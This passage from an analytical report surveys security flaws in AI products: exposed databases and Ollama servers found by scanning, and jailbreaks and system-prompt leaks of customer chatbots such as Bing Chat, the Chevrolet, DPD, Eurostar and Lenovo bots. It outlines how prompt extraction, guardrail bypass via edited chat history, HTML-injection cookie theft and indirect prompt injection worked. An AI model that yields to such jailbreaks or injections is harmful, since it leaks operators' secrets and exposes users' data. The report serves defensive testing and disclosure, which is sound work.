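4. The harm done: Tenable rates a ClickHouse server without a login as a medium risk, 5.3 out of 10, a fixed score that takes no account of what a particular database contains. OWASP goes too far in the other direction. It says the exposure involved over a million chat records, whereas Wiz reported over a million log entries, only some of which need have contained chats. OWASP also says that the exposure triggered regulators' investigations. But the OECD's monitor lists a news report of the Italian regulator's request for information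 dated 28 January, the day before Wiz published. According to Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, that regulator wanted to know what personal data DeepSeek collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. Luttwak told Reuters he believed that others had found the database too, but the only reason he gave was that it had been so easy to find.

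## Open databases, storage and model servers found by mass scanning

Someone who finds a mistake like DeepSeek's open database by hand can write a program to look for it elsewhere, and in 2026 several researchers reported thousands of open systems at a time. Two mistakes recur in their reports. In one, an app gives every visitor a database key, but the database has no rules limiting who can read what. In the other, someone puts a model server built for a trusted network on a public address.

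### A public key without rules

On a traditional website, software on the server queries the database for the visitor, using a password that stays on the server. Supabase and Google's Firebase, two popular services for building apps, let developers leave out that software. The app then queries the database directly from the browser or phone, so its code has to include a key, and anyone who downloads the code can read the key.

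There is nothing wrong with this in itself, because the key only identifies the project. The protection comes from rules attached to the tables, which Supabase calls Row Level Security. If the furniture shop used Supabase, a rule on its orders table could let each customer read only the rows with their own account number. Without any rules, anyone with the public key could access the whole table.

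Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral at the end of January 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all of the code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the company's researchers found a way to read and change everything in Moltbook's database within minutes.

The researchers opened the site in a browser and found the address and public key of Moltbook's Supabase project in the page's JavaScript files. Finding the key didn't prove there was a flaw, so they used it to request a few rows from the table of agents. If access rules had been in place, they would have received an empty list or an error. Instead they received the secret tokens that agents use to log in, including those of the site's best-known accounts. To find other tables, they requested some that didn't exist and got error messages containing the names of real ones. They also got a description of the database's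 structure through a second interface. In all, about 4.75 million records were exposed.

Those records included 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's API. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. The records also showed that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 agents each, so the network was less autonomous than it looked.

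Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook secured the first tables by 23:29. An hour later the researchers found they could still edit posts, and confirmed it by changing a live one. Moltbook then blocked editing, which also stopped the researchers from changing the post back. Within minutes the researchers found another open table, containing more than 29,000 email addresses. Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00, a little over three hours after the first message. Wiz calls its review "non-intrusive", but that description doesn't fit editing a live post. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same misconfiguration.

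The ability to edit posts mattered more on Moltbook than it would on most websites because its readers were AI agents. A missing database rule meant that an outsider could have put instructions into a popular post for agents to follow, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

Moltbook's open tables fit the grade "found by hand where a fixed tool would have sufficed". RowShield's *Free Supabase Security Probe* describes a tool that takes an app's web address, finds the key in the downloaded code, lists the tables and tries to read one row from each, usually in under ten seconds. This kind of check wasn't new when Moltbook appeared. The CVE catalogue had listed missing access rules in apps built with Lovable, a platform that builds apps from plain-language descriptions, since May 2025. According to a social-media post quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a researcher scanned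 1,645 Lovable apps that year and found 170 with databases anyone could read.

Recognition is the least certain of the four conditions in this case. Posts on a social network are meant to be public, so a readable table becomes a finding only when a person notices, or a rule detects, that one of its columns holds login tokens. RowShield's probe sends only read requests, and the company acknowledges that an outsider can't inspect the access rules. The probe would have reported that Moltbook's tables were open, but not that its posts could be edited.

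### Chat histories in open storage

Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its maker claims it has more than 50 million users. An independent researcher who goes by Harry found that he could read the app's Firebase database. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. He extracted a sample of a million messages. Some users had asked for help with suicide notes, and others had asked how to make drugs.

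Accounts of the flaw differ slightly. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes the common mistake of setting Firebase's access rules to public, which lets anyone with the project's address read the data. According to 404 Media, Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user with access to the stored data. If 404 Media is right, the database required a login but accepted one that an outsider had just created, so a scanner that looked only for databases without a login would have missed it. The flaw would still meet the access condition, because anyone could create an account.

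Harry told Codeway, the app's developer, about the flaw on 20 January 2026, and Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* says that the company reportedly fixed all its apps within hours. He had found the flaw in Chat & Ask AI by hand, which led him to build a scanner for the same mistake. The scanner found it in 103 of the 200 iOS apps he tested, so the affected apps other than Chat & Ask AI belong under "found by a tool".

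The share is higher in Firehound, the public registry where Harry lists his results. When 9to5Mac published *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data*, 196 of the 198 listed apps exposed user data. That doesn't show how common such leaks are, because the registry is a list of leaky apps, and heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* notes that the criteria for checking an app are unclear. The result of 103 out of 200 seems closer to a real rate, but its reliability depends on how those 200 apps were chosen, which the reports don't explain. It isn't specific to AI apps either, since Firehound also covers categories such as health, education and entertainment.

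Even for a single app, the counts differ. Firehound reported that Chat & Ask AI had exposed 406 million records from 18 million users, while Harry described fewer messages but more users to 404 Media. A record is not necessarily a message, which may explain Firehound's higher record count but not its lower user count.

Researchers can measure this kind of exposure without reading anybody's conversations. In *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, MrBruh describes downloading 1.5 million Android apps and extracting valid Firebase settings from 800,000 of them, many of which used Firebase only for analytics. The scanner then requested only the number of rows in each open collection, so MrBruh had to assume, from an earlier scan, what kind of data the rows held.

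Like a database, a storage bucket (a cloud folder with its own web address) can leak its contents if its settings let strangers open it. 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to several companies' models, had a bucket on Microsoft's Azure cloud that anyone could open. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files there, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Most of the data was images, video and audio, but more than 144,000 files were chat logs with users' prompts and the model's answers. Some contained home addresses and dates of birth.

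The bucket held customer-support chatbot conversations from one of 302.ai's customers, a sex doll manufacturer. The manufacturer's own customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. An outside test of the manufacturer's chat page would have found nothing wrong because the logs were at a different company's address. A business that tests only its own endpoints would miss this kind of leak. 302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews thought somebody had probably opened the bucket by accident, and found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything.

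The case most like DeepSeek's is that of Vyro AI, a Pakistani company whose apps include the chatbots Chatly and Chatbotx. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that Cybernews found an unsecured Elasticsearch server (another kind of database used for logs) leaking 116 gigabytes of user logs, including login tokens. Search engines had already indexed the server, so a stranger could have found it without running a scan.

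### Apps built with AI

Some of the largest counts from 2026 concern apps that were built by AI but may not contain a model. If Lovable writes a booking page for a clinic, the result is an ordinary web app. A leak from it shows something about AI coding tools but isn't a flaw in an AI product. Moltbook was both an AI-built app and an AI product, because AI wrote its code and AI agents were its users.

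In September, the security company UpGuard reported that it had read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in. More than half contained personal data, according to Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, and UpGuard blamed apps designed by AI coding agents. The data was exposed in the same way as at Moltbook. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, adds that some of the affected services held messages and payment information.

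A study of 159,041 Lovable apps followed in November. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that about 4,000 of them were leaking data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. That is about 2.5%, compared with 10% in the scan of 1,645 apps from 2025. The two groups of researchers may have chosen their apps differently and defined a leak differently, so the lower rate does not show that Lovable's apps had become safer.

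Lovable disputes the 2025 CVE entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. The dispute is over whether the thousands of leaks are separate deployment mistakes or the result of one product flaw, an unsafe way of generating apps.

The largest figure, and the one that needs the most care, comes from the Israeli security company Red Access, which said in May that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible web assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, drawing on a report in WIRED, describes the method as searching Google and Bing for pages on those platforms' domains. This required no break-in, and on some of the platforms an app was public unless its owner changed a setting.

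Reports differ on how many of the 380,000 assets were leaks. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) says that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News (2026), summarising Red Access's own report, says that roughly 5,000 looked corporate and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. PPC Land says that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no security controls and close to 2,000 exposed private data. By these counts, only about 0.5% to 1.3% of the assets were leaks.

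The platforms objected to Red Access's research. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior". A spokesperson for Base44 said that two of the supposedly exposed apps were public because their owners wanted them to be. Lovable and Base44 also complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses they needed to investigate.

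They have a point about the 380,000 as a whole, but not about every app. Axios opened several of them and found full conversations between a British cabinet supplier and its customers, and internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. Red Access's examples also included a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium, with hotel and dinner reservations, which the couple may have been willing to share. A fixed tool can establish that a page needs no login, but someone has to read the page to decide whether its owner meant it to be public. A language model could now do most of that reading.

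A November report about Grok Build, another tool for making apps with AI, has the same problem. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) says that a company called Claroc found more than 35,000 Grok Build apps that anyone could open without signing in. The medical exams in the headline are clearly a leak, but the 35,000 is a count of apps without a login, and many of them may have contained no private data.

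### Model servers on public addresses

Ollama lets people run language models on their own computers. It has no login because, by default, only programs on the same computer can reach it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, explains that if the operator changes a single setting so that Ollama accepts connections on a public address, anyone on the internet can use it.

An operator may have a good reason to change the setting. If the furniture shop runs its website on one machine and its model on another, the model server has to accept requests over the network. A login in front of the model server would keep strangers out. Hou and colleagues add that container software and port forwarding can expose a service more widely than its operator realises. They also describe Ollama's API as public by default, which conflicts with SentinelLABS's account, but both say the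 API has no built-in authentication.

A stranger can do more than chat with an open Ollama server. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, lists other actions the API allows without a login, including downloading new models onto the machine, deleting existing ones and creating a model with a new system prompt. The author confirmed on a private installation that the server would delete a model on request. On the furniture shop's server, an intruder could create a version of the assistant with a different system prompt, and might get customers to talk to it if the shop's website loaded models by name.

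Other AI software is open less often. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* reports that a scan by the security company Intruder found 24 of more than 12,000 Open WebUI installations without a login. Hou and colleagues had measured a similarly low rate for the same program. Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, was open in 92 of more than 2,650 installations. One of the open installations displayed the entire workings of a chatbot service that other businesses used, along with a list of its stored credentials, but not the passwords and keys themselves.

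If the response rates in Hou and colleagues' samples hold for their full counts, about 133,000 of the 320,102 services would have answered a request without a login, and about 94% of those were Ollama servers. Headlines about exposed AI infrastructure are therefore mostly about Ollama servers that don't require a login.

### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about a thousand to 175,000. The scans below counted different things, and only some checked whether a model would respond.

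| Scan | Date | How it found servers | Ollama servers | What answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA, a search index | 155,423 services | 57% of a sample of 384 responded to requests for text |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan, a search index | 1,139 | 18% |
| Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) | September 2025, one day | Own scan of every port | 21,100 hosts, or 10,600 without likely decoys | About 1,500 answered a prompt |
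| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Repeated scans with Censys | 175,108 hosts | Not tested with prompts |
| Marr | After September 2025 | Names such as "ai" and "llm" in public records of web certificates | Over 5,200 | 31% answered "Hello" |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan | Over 25,000 | 8–12% of a sample of 254 were running a model at the time |

SentinelLABS's total counts every address where the scanners detected Ollama at any time in 293 days, and 36% of those addresses appeared only once. More than half of the addresses were on telecom networks, where home connections often change address, so one computer could count several times. Only 13% of the addresses, about 23,000, appeared in more than 100 observations.

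A rough estimate of the daily average is much closer to the snapshots than this total is. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each available host about once a day, then about 24,700 hosts were available on an average day. That is not far from the 21,100 that Censys saw in September 2025 or the 25,000 that insecurestack found the following April.

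It also casts doubt on a claim of rapid growth. insecurestack compares the 25,000 servers with Cisco's 1,139, a 22-fold increase in seven months, and argues that better indexing by Shodan can't explain all of it. But Censys found more than 20,000 in the same month that Cisco found 1,139, so most of the servers Cisco didn't count were evidently already online, and Shodan or Cisco's query missed them. The increase from Censys's figure is less than a fifth, though this compares counts from two different indexes.

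Decoys also inflate the totals. Security companies run honeypots, which imitate vulnerable servers, to watch who attacks them. Over half of the hosts in Censys's snapshot were in one of Amazon's networks, and more than 70% of the hosts there ran at least 49 different services. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host ran more than 26. Dozens of unrelated services on one host suggest a decoy, because real servers seldom offer that many. When Censys removed hosts with more than 45 services, its total fell by half. SentinelLABS doesn't mention a similar correction.

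Hou and colleagues found that 6,206 services under a single domain shared just two network addresses, which may have the same cause. They suggest that someone was reusing a hosting template. Under Censys's rule, both addresses would have counted as likely decoys. Counting services instead of hosts would also give such addresses thousands of times the weight of an ordinary server.

The figure of 155,423 Ollama services in April 2025 is hard to reconcile with 21,100 hosts in September. Servers that had gone offline but remained in the index can't be the main explanation, because 80% of the sampled services responded to at least one request. Decoys and services counted more than once may account for much of the gap. Until someone rechecks the original list, the lower figure is the safer estimate of how many real servers are open on a given day.

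The percentages are also hard to compare, because Intruder selected its servers by name. A machine whose address begins with "llm" has probably been set up for regular use, so it is more likely to answer than one forgotten in a cloud account. This may explain some of the rise from Cisco's 18% to Intruder's 31%, which Marr presents as an upward trend. Censys, which didn't select by name, got an answer from about one in seven hosts after removing decoys, close to Cisco's rate in the same month.

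A server that didn't answer "Hello" may still have lacked a login. Intruder sent the greeting to servers that had already listed a model, so they were at least partly open to strangers. Some may have failed to answer because the model was too large to load or the request timed out. The 31% is best read as the share of servers on which a stranger could immediately run a model. The share without a login is probably higher.

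More than a quarter of the Ollama installations that Censys's scan found were not on the program's usual port, so a scan of only that port would have missed them.

### When an open server does harm

An open server is not always harmful. Marr found many chatbots that companies had obviously built for public use, with sensible restrictions on what they would discuss. Others belong to hobbyists who may not care if a stranger sends a question, and decoys are left open on purpose. insecurestack notes that an outsider can't tell whether a rented machine running a small model is a student's side project or part of a regulated company's service.

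Ollama also differs from the databases in that it doesn't store messages, according to Marr, so an open server doesn't reveal anyone's past conversations. The main loss is usually the computing time a stranger uses, which the owner pays for and which can still be expensive. Intruder found 518 models that were gateways to commercial systems, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a stranger could run up charges on the owner's account or generate abusive material in the owner's name.

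SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calling, and it considers tools combined with a missing login the most severe risk it observed. But advertised support means only that the model can call tools, not that the owner has connected it to a customer database or a payment system. An outside tester could find out only by trying to use such a connection, which without permission would usually be illegal and could cause damage.

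Severity scores are little help in comparing these exposures. insecurestack cites a Tenable rating of 10 out of 10 for an Ollama server without a login, while Tenable gives an open database like DeepSeek's only 5.3, even though most people would rather have a stranger use their spare computing power than read their conversations.

A count of open servers is the number an attacker could try. The number that would cause serious harm is much smaller and mostly unknown. There are fewer exposed chat databases, but researchers saw the private data in them.

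### Detecting a known flaw by its version

The exposures described so far come from configuration, so an operator could fix them without changing the software. But CVE-2026-7482 is a flaw in Ollama itself that can leak the contents of the program's memory. Scanners did not discover it, but they can find servers that still run an affected version.

Detecting flaws by version number works only if the server returns one. In Hou and colleagues' sample of 384 Ollama services, 289 returned their list of models but only 9 returned a version number. Hou and colleagues suggest that operators had restricted access to the version number, although it seems less sensitive than a list of models. If the same pattern held today, a scanner that relied on the version request would miss most of the affected servers and might record them as having no known flaw. It could also wrongly flag a server whose operator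 had blocked the vulnerable function but not updated the software.

Hou and colleagues sampled installations of Jupyter Notebook, a tool for running code in a browser, and found that about 13% exposed details such as the version. Anyone, including attackers, could use these details to look up known weaknesses.

Results based on versions also go out of date quickly. Marr describes checking one AI tool, which he doesn't name, and finding serious known vulnerabilities in over 90% of installations. When Intruder checked again a week later, a flaw that let outsiders run their own code had become public overnight. No installation had the fix, so the share of vulnerable servers rose to 100% without anyone having made them less secure.

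## Leaked system prompts and direct jailbreaks of customer chatbots

To find a flaw in a customer chatbot, a tester has to send it messages and decide whether the replies break a rule. A scan that only finds the chat page open hasn't found a flaw, because the company wants the public to use it. Since 2023, customers and security researchers have published many replies that broke rules. In some, the chatbot printed its system prompt. In others, a direct jailbreak got it to make promises or write things its operator would never have approved. Few of these cases harmed anyone, and security professionals disagree about whether to call them vulnerabilities.

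### Three early cases

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to print its instructions by asking for the text that came before his first message. The instructions included its internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against revealing that name. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained much the same text by posing as a developer. Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine. The leak was embarrassing but did not expose anyone's data.

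A language model can make up a plausible system prompt, so it matters that two people got the same text. Long passages that come back unchanged in separate conversations are much more likely to be real, and a program can compare them. It is doubtful whether a suitable automated check already existed, because although researchers had described the technique in 2022, hardly any prompt scanners existed when Bing Chat appeared. The request needed no knowledge of Bing Chat, so the leak fits best under "found by hand where a fixed tool would have sufficed".

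In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, instructed the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to accept whatever a customer proposed. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe SUV, and the chatbot agreed. Bakke didn't get the car, and the dealership took the chatbot down.

This case is harder to grade because a scanner would have needed information about the dealership's business to find the flaw. A stored list of prompts would not include an offer to buy a Tahoe, and a general-purpose judge might not flag a car dealer's chatbot for agreeing to sell a car. Some scanners now write their tests from a description of the chatbot, but in 2023 finding the flaw probably required an adaptive prober.

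A month later, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to trace a missing parcel through the chatbot of the delivery company DPD. It couldn't help, so he asked it to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was, and it did both. DPD blamed an error in a recent update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. A fixed tool with only a list of swear words would have caught this if somebody had run it between the update and Beauchamp's chat.

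### Eurostar and Lenovo

Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners examined the train operator Eurostar's chatbot in 2025, under the company's published policy for reporting flaws. Willing (2025) explains in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that the customer's browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with every new message. A guardrail, a filter in front of the model, checked each message and signed the ones it approved, but the server verified only the signature on the latest message. Donald could therefore edit an earlier message in his browser, end with a harmless one, and get unapproved text to the model. He used this method to obtain the system prompt and the model's name.

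Donald found two further weaknesses. The system prompt instructed the model to reply in HTML, the code of web pages, and the chat window displayed whatever HTML it received. He could therefore make the window run his own code, a flaw known as cross-site scripting (XSS). As far as he showed, this worked only in his own browser, which made it "self-XSS" and much less serious. The server also accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages. If another customer's browser could have loaded a conversation he had prepared, his code might have run there too, but he didn't test this. A test with two of his own browser sessions might have settled the question without touching anyone else's data.

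Pen Test Partners first wrote to Eurostar on 11 June and again a week later but received no answer, according to City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. After a colleague of Donald's contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, the company suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing in December, though Donald said he didn't know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

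Finding Eurostar's flaws required a tester that could adapt. The guardrail would have checked every message a prompt scanner typed into the chat page, and getting around it meant studying the traffic and working out what the server failed to check. Once someone has found such a flaw, a fixed tool can test for it elsewhere. The ACTION AI Institute, a research centre led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied 20 plugins that website owners install to add a chatbot. Eight of them, used by more than 1,500 websites, also failed to verify the chat history. A fixed tool could send each one a conversation with an invented earlier reply and see whether the chatbot accepted it.

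The same study found leaks that required no jailbreak. Three plugins, used by more than 500 websites, put the system prompt in the requests that a visitor's browser sent, so anyone could read it in the browser's developer tools. Three plugins on more than 250 university websites gave out word-for-word copies of documents that administrators had supplied. A fixed tool could find a system prompt in a browser's traffic, but it would need a rule for telling a system prompt from other text.

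A flaw in Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, had more serious consequences. Researchers at Cybernews found it on 22 July 2025. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot* describes a single 400-character message that began with an ordinary question about a laptop. The rest of the message got Lena to answer with HTML that made the browser send its session cookies to a server the researchers controlled. A session cookie keeps a person logged in, so somebody who steals one can use the account without a password.

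The flaw was dangerous because support staff could open the same conversation. An attacker with a support agent's cookie could have logged in to Lenovo's support system as that agent and perhaps read other customers' chats. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had dealt with the flaw by 18 August. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* says it is unclear whether anyone exploited it before then.

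OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) attributes the case to prompt injection and XSS, which differ in how hard they are to find. The attack message had to request several formats in the order that Lenovo's server expected, which suggests some trial and error, so the whole attack belongs under "needs an adaptive prober". But a fixed tool can ask any chatbot to include a picture from the tester's own server, open the reply in a browser, and check whether the browser fetches the picture. The browser is necessary because the text alone doesn't show whether the chat window will act on it.

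Testers at the security company Quarkslab ran a prompt scanner called Spikee against a client's chatbot. The results contained evidence that the chatbot's replies could include images from outside addresses, but a person had to recognise it. The testers then combined this behaviour with ordinary web flaws to reach an administrator's account.

Willing mentions two other cases from 2025. Researchers got the chatbot of Yellow.ai, a company that sells customer-service chatbots, to write code that could have stolen session cookies. This is similar to the Lenovo case, and the same split grade seems right. Testers also got harmful content from Snapchat's My AI by framing their requests as storytelling. Prompt scanners have used this kind of framing for years, so a fixed tool would have been enough to find the flaw.

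### When a leaked system prompt matters

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use it as a security control. OWASP reasons that an attacker who never sees the exact wording can still work out most of the rules by sending messages and watching the replies. It also argues that when a leak does real damage, the developer has usually made an earlier mistake, such as putting a password in the prompt or relying on the model to decide what each user is allowed to do.

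The simplest example is a credential in the system prompt, such as the key to a connected tool. Anyone who extracts the prompt can use the key elsewhere. The developer should have stored it somewhere the model can't read.

The harm from leaking an internal rule depends on where the rule is enforced. OWASP imagines a bank whose system prompt sets a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the bank's software enforces the limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns very little. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer can exceed it by getting the model to ignore it, and one who has read the prompt knows what to try. Keeping the prompt secret is a poor substitute for enforcing the limit in software.

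A leaked prompt can also help an attacker find a different flaw. OWASP gives the example of a prompt that names the type of database behind a tool, which helps an attacker choose an SQL injection. At Eurostar, an attacker who read the instruction to write replies in HTML would have known to look closely at the chat window.

The 2026 edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August, keeps this reasoning but widens the entry. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and also covers tool descriptions and documents that the software retrieves for the model. Its severity ratings range from informational to critical, the rating for leaks that lead to broad data exposure or let an attacker run code on the system.

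Some companies have stopped trying to hide their prompts. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI has published those of its chatbot Grok. The ACTION AI Institute points out that other companies regard theirs as intellectual property, and a business that has spent months refining a prompt may have a commercial reason to keep it from competitors. Reading a prompt is much less dangerous than rewriting it, which was possible with the stored system prompts of McKinsey's Lilli.

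### What bug bounties exclude

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws, so their rules give a fair idea of what a company will call a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000, but typically pays nothing for reports of attempts to leak the system prompt or of prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Microsoft applies the same exclusions to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot succeeded Bing Chat, so Liu's discovery would probably earn him nothing today.

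The other large laboratories have similar rules. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* (March 2025 version) accept an extracted prompt only if it contains sensitive information, and exclude jailbreaks in a user's own session. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its main programme. The safety programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March also excludes jailbreaks, but accepts reports of replies that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning.

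In its July 2024 rules, OpenAI wrote that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can add a missing password in minutes, but blocking one jailbreak leaves countless other wordings that might work. Any customer could also find and submit a few more in an afternoon, and someone would have to read every submission.

Despite these exclusions, the laboratories have set up separate routes for reporting jailbreaks that could help somebody do serious harm. Getting a parcel company's chatbot to swear is not in that category. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably produce forbidden answers whatever the question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the program's questions on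 biological safety.

One test of whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability is whether the attack crossed a security boundary, such as the one between two customers' data. Lenovo's flaw qualifies because the code could run in a support agent's browser. Under Microsoft's rules, XSS can earn up to $8,000. Most of what Donald demonstrated at Eurostar doesn't qualify, because the chatbot held no customer data, the system prompt gave him no further access, and the code ran only in his own window. But the HTML flaw is a real bug, and it would have become serious if Eurostar had let staff read conversations or given the chatbot access to bookings. Both companies displayed HTML from a model without checking it, but the harm differed because Lenovo's support agents could open the conversation.

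The Chevrolet and DPD cases didn't cross such a boundary either. They are still product flaws in an ordinary sense, because the companies gave customers chatbots that didn't follow instructions. It seems reasonable to include them in a record of AI product flaws but count them separately from flaws that expose data.

The exclusions may also distort the public record. OWASP's 2026 list combines a vote by practitioners with a corpus of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first, but that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that companies tell researchers not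 to report jailbreaks and leaked prompts as vulnerabilities, so fewer of them are recorded.

### How prompt scanners work

A prompt scanner's design determines which of these cases it could have caught. garak, a scanner associated with Nvidia, relies mostly on stored prompts that have worked in published research. It usually sends each prompt several times and judges the replies mostly by looking for certain words or phrases. Its report includes every prompt, reply and verdict, so a person can check the verdicts.

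PyRIT, Microsoft's scanner, uses a model to write attacks. The user sets a goal, the model writes a message, and the software can then translate or otherwise disguise it. In multi-turn conversations, a judging model decides after each reply whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. A wrong verdict can therefore end an attack too early and make the final score inaccurate.

Giskard starts from the user's description of the chatbot. One model draws up requirements for it, another writes prompts meant to make it break them, and a judging model checks each reply against the requirements. With promptfoo, another widely used open-source scanner, the user describes the chatbot's purpose and selects kinds of risk. A model then writes test messages for each risk, and a judging model grades the replies. The user can also choose to disguise the messages or spread an attack over several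 turns.

A scanner that works from a user's description of a chatbot could have tested the Chevrolet chatbot against the dealer's rules. If the user wrote that the chatbot answers questions for a car dealer and must not agree prices, the scanner could generate offers and treat any acceptance as a failure. An outside tester would have to guess the rules, but could safely assume that the chatbot should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

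Scanning a customer chatbot also takes more preparation than scanning a bare model. The scanner has to imitate the chat page's requests, including their identifiers and, at Eurostar, their signatures. The website may limit how many messages a visitor can send. Quarkslab's testers could send many because the product they tested had no effective limit, which they counted as a separate flaw.

### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

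Brokman and colleagues tested four models with garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval, a scanner from Meta that focuses on insecure code. They used about 5,000 prompts and labelled more than a thousand replies by hand to check the scanners' classifications.

By the scanners' own counts, 55% of garak's jailbreak prompts succeeded on GPT-4o, as did 49% of CyberSecEval's, 9% of PyRIT's and 8% of Giskard's. The margin of error for garak on those prompts was about 17%, which seems too small to explain the gap, so most of it probably came from differences between the scanners' prompts. A company's claim that its chatbot resisted 91% of jailbreaks therefore means little unless the company also names the scanner.

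Stored prompts succeeded more often than prompts written by a model during the test, but models judged replies with fewer errors than word-matching rules did. The 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks came from garak, whose margin of error reached 26% on one group of prompts. Some of the other figures look like misprints, such as PyRIT's 0.01% margin of error on one model, which is too small to measure with about a thousand labelled replies.

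Automated graders passed some unsafe replies and failed some safe ones. One rule counted any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model agreed to write unethical content. Another rule missed a successful jailbreak because the reply lacked a colon. A judging model scored a reply as safe because it began with a refusal, even though it then gave the forbidden advice. Giskard once failed a good refusal for not offering users a way to report problems, which was not a real requirement of the test.

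Brokman and colleagues suggest that regulators set a minimum accuracy for each kind of flaw. A scanner below that minimum would not count as testing for that flaw, even if its list contained the right prompts. The recognition condition for reach grades works the same way.

These results describe software from the second half of 2024. Judging models have improved much since then, and a current one would probably not misjudge the two-part reply. However, better models do not fix a rule that searches for the word "unethical". The comparison also tested models directly, without the guardrails and chat windows that caused much of the trouble at Eurostar and Lenovo.

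### How many tries it takes

A single clean run proves little, so a tester needs to know how often to repeat a prompt. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a prompt works 2% of the time, trying it 100 times has about an 87% chance of finding the flaw (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87).

| Success rate per try | Found in 1 try | Found in 10 tries | Found in 100 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
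|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost certain | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, a prompt that fails 100 times out of 100 could still have a true success rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After five failures out of five, the rate could be as high as 45%. A scanner that sends each prompt five times can therefore find jailbreaks that work reliably, but it gives almost no assurance about ones that work only occasionally.

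An attack that works only occasionally can still matter, depending on what the attacker gains from a success. Someone who wants a system prompt needs to succeed only once. OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold helps keep out unreliable reports, but it also excludes an attack that works 2% of the time, even though a patient attacker could repeat it with little effort, for example by sending more emails in an indirect prompt injection.

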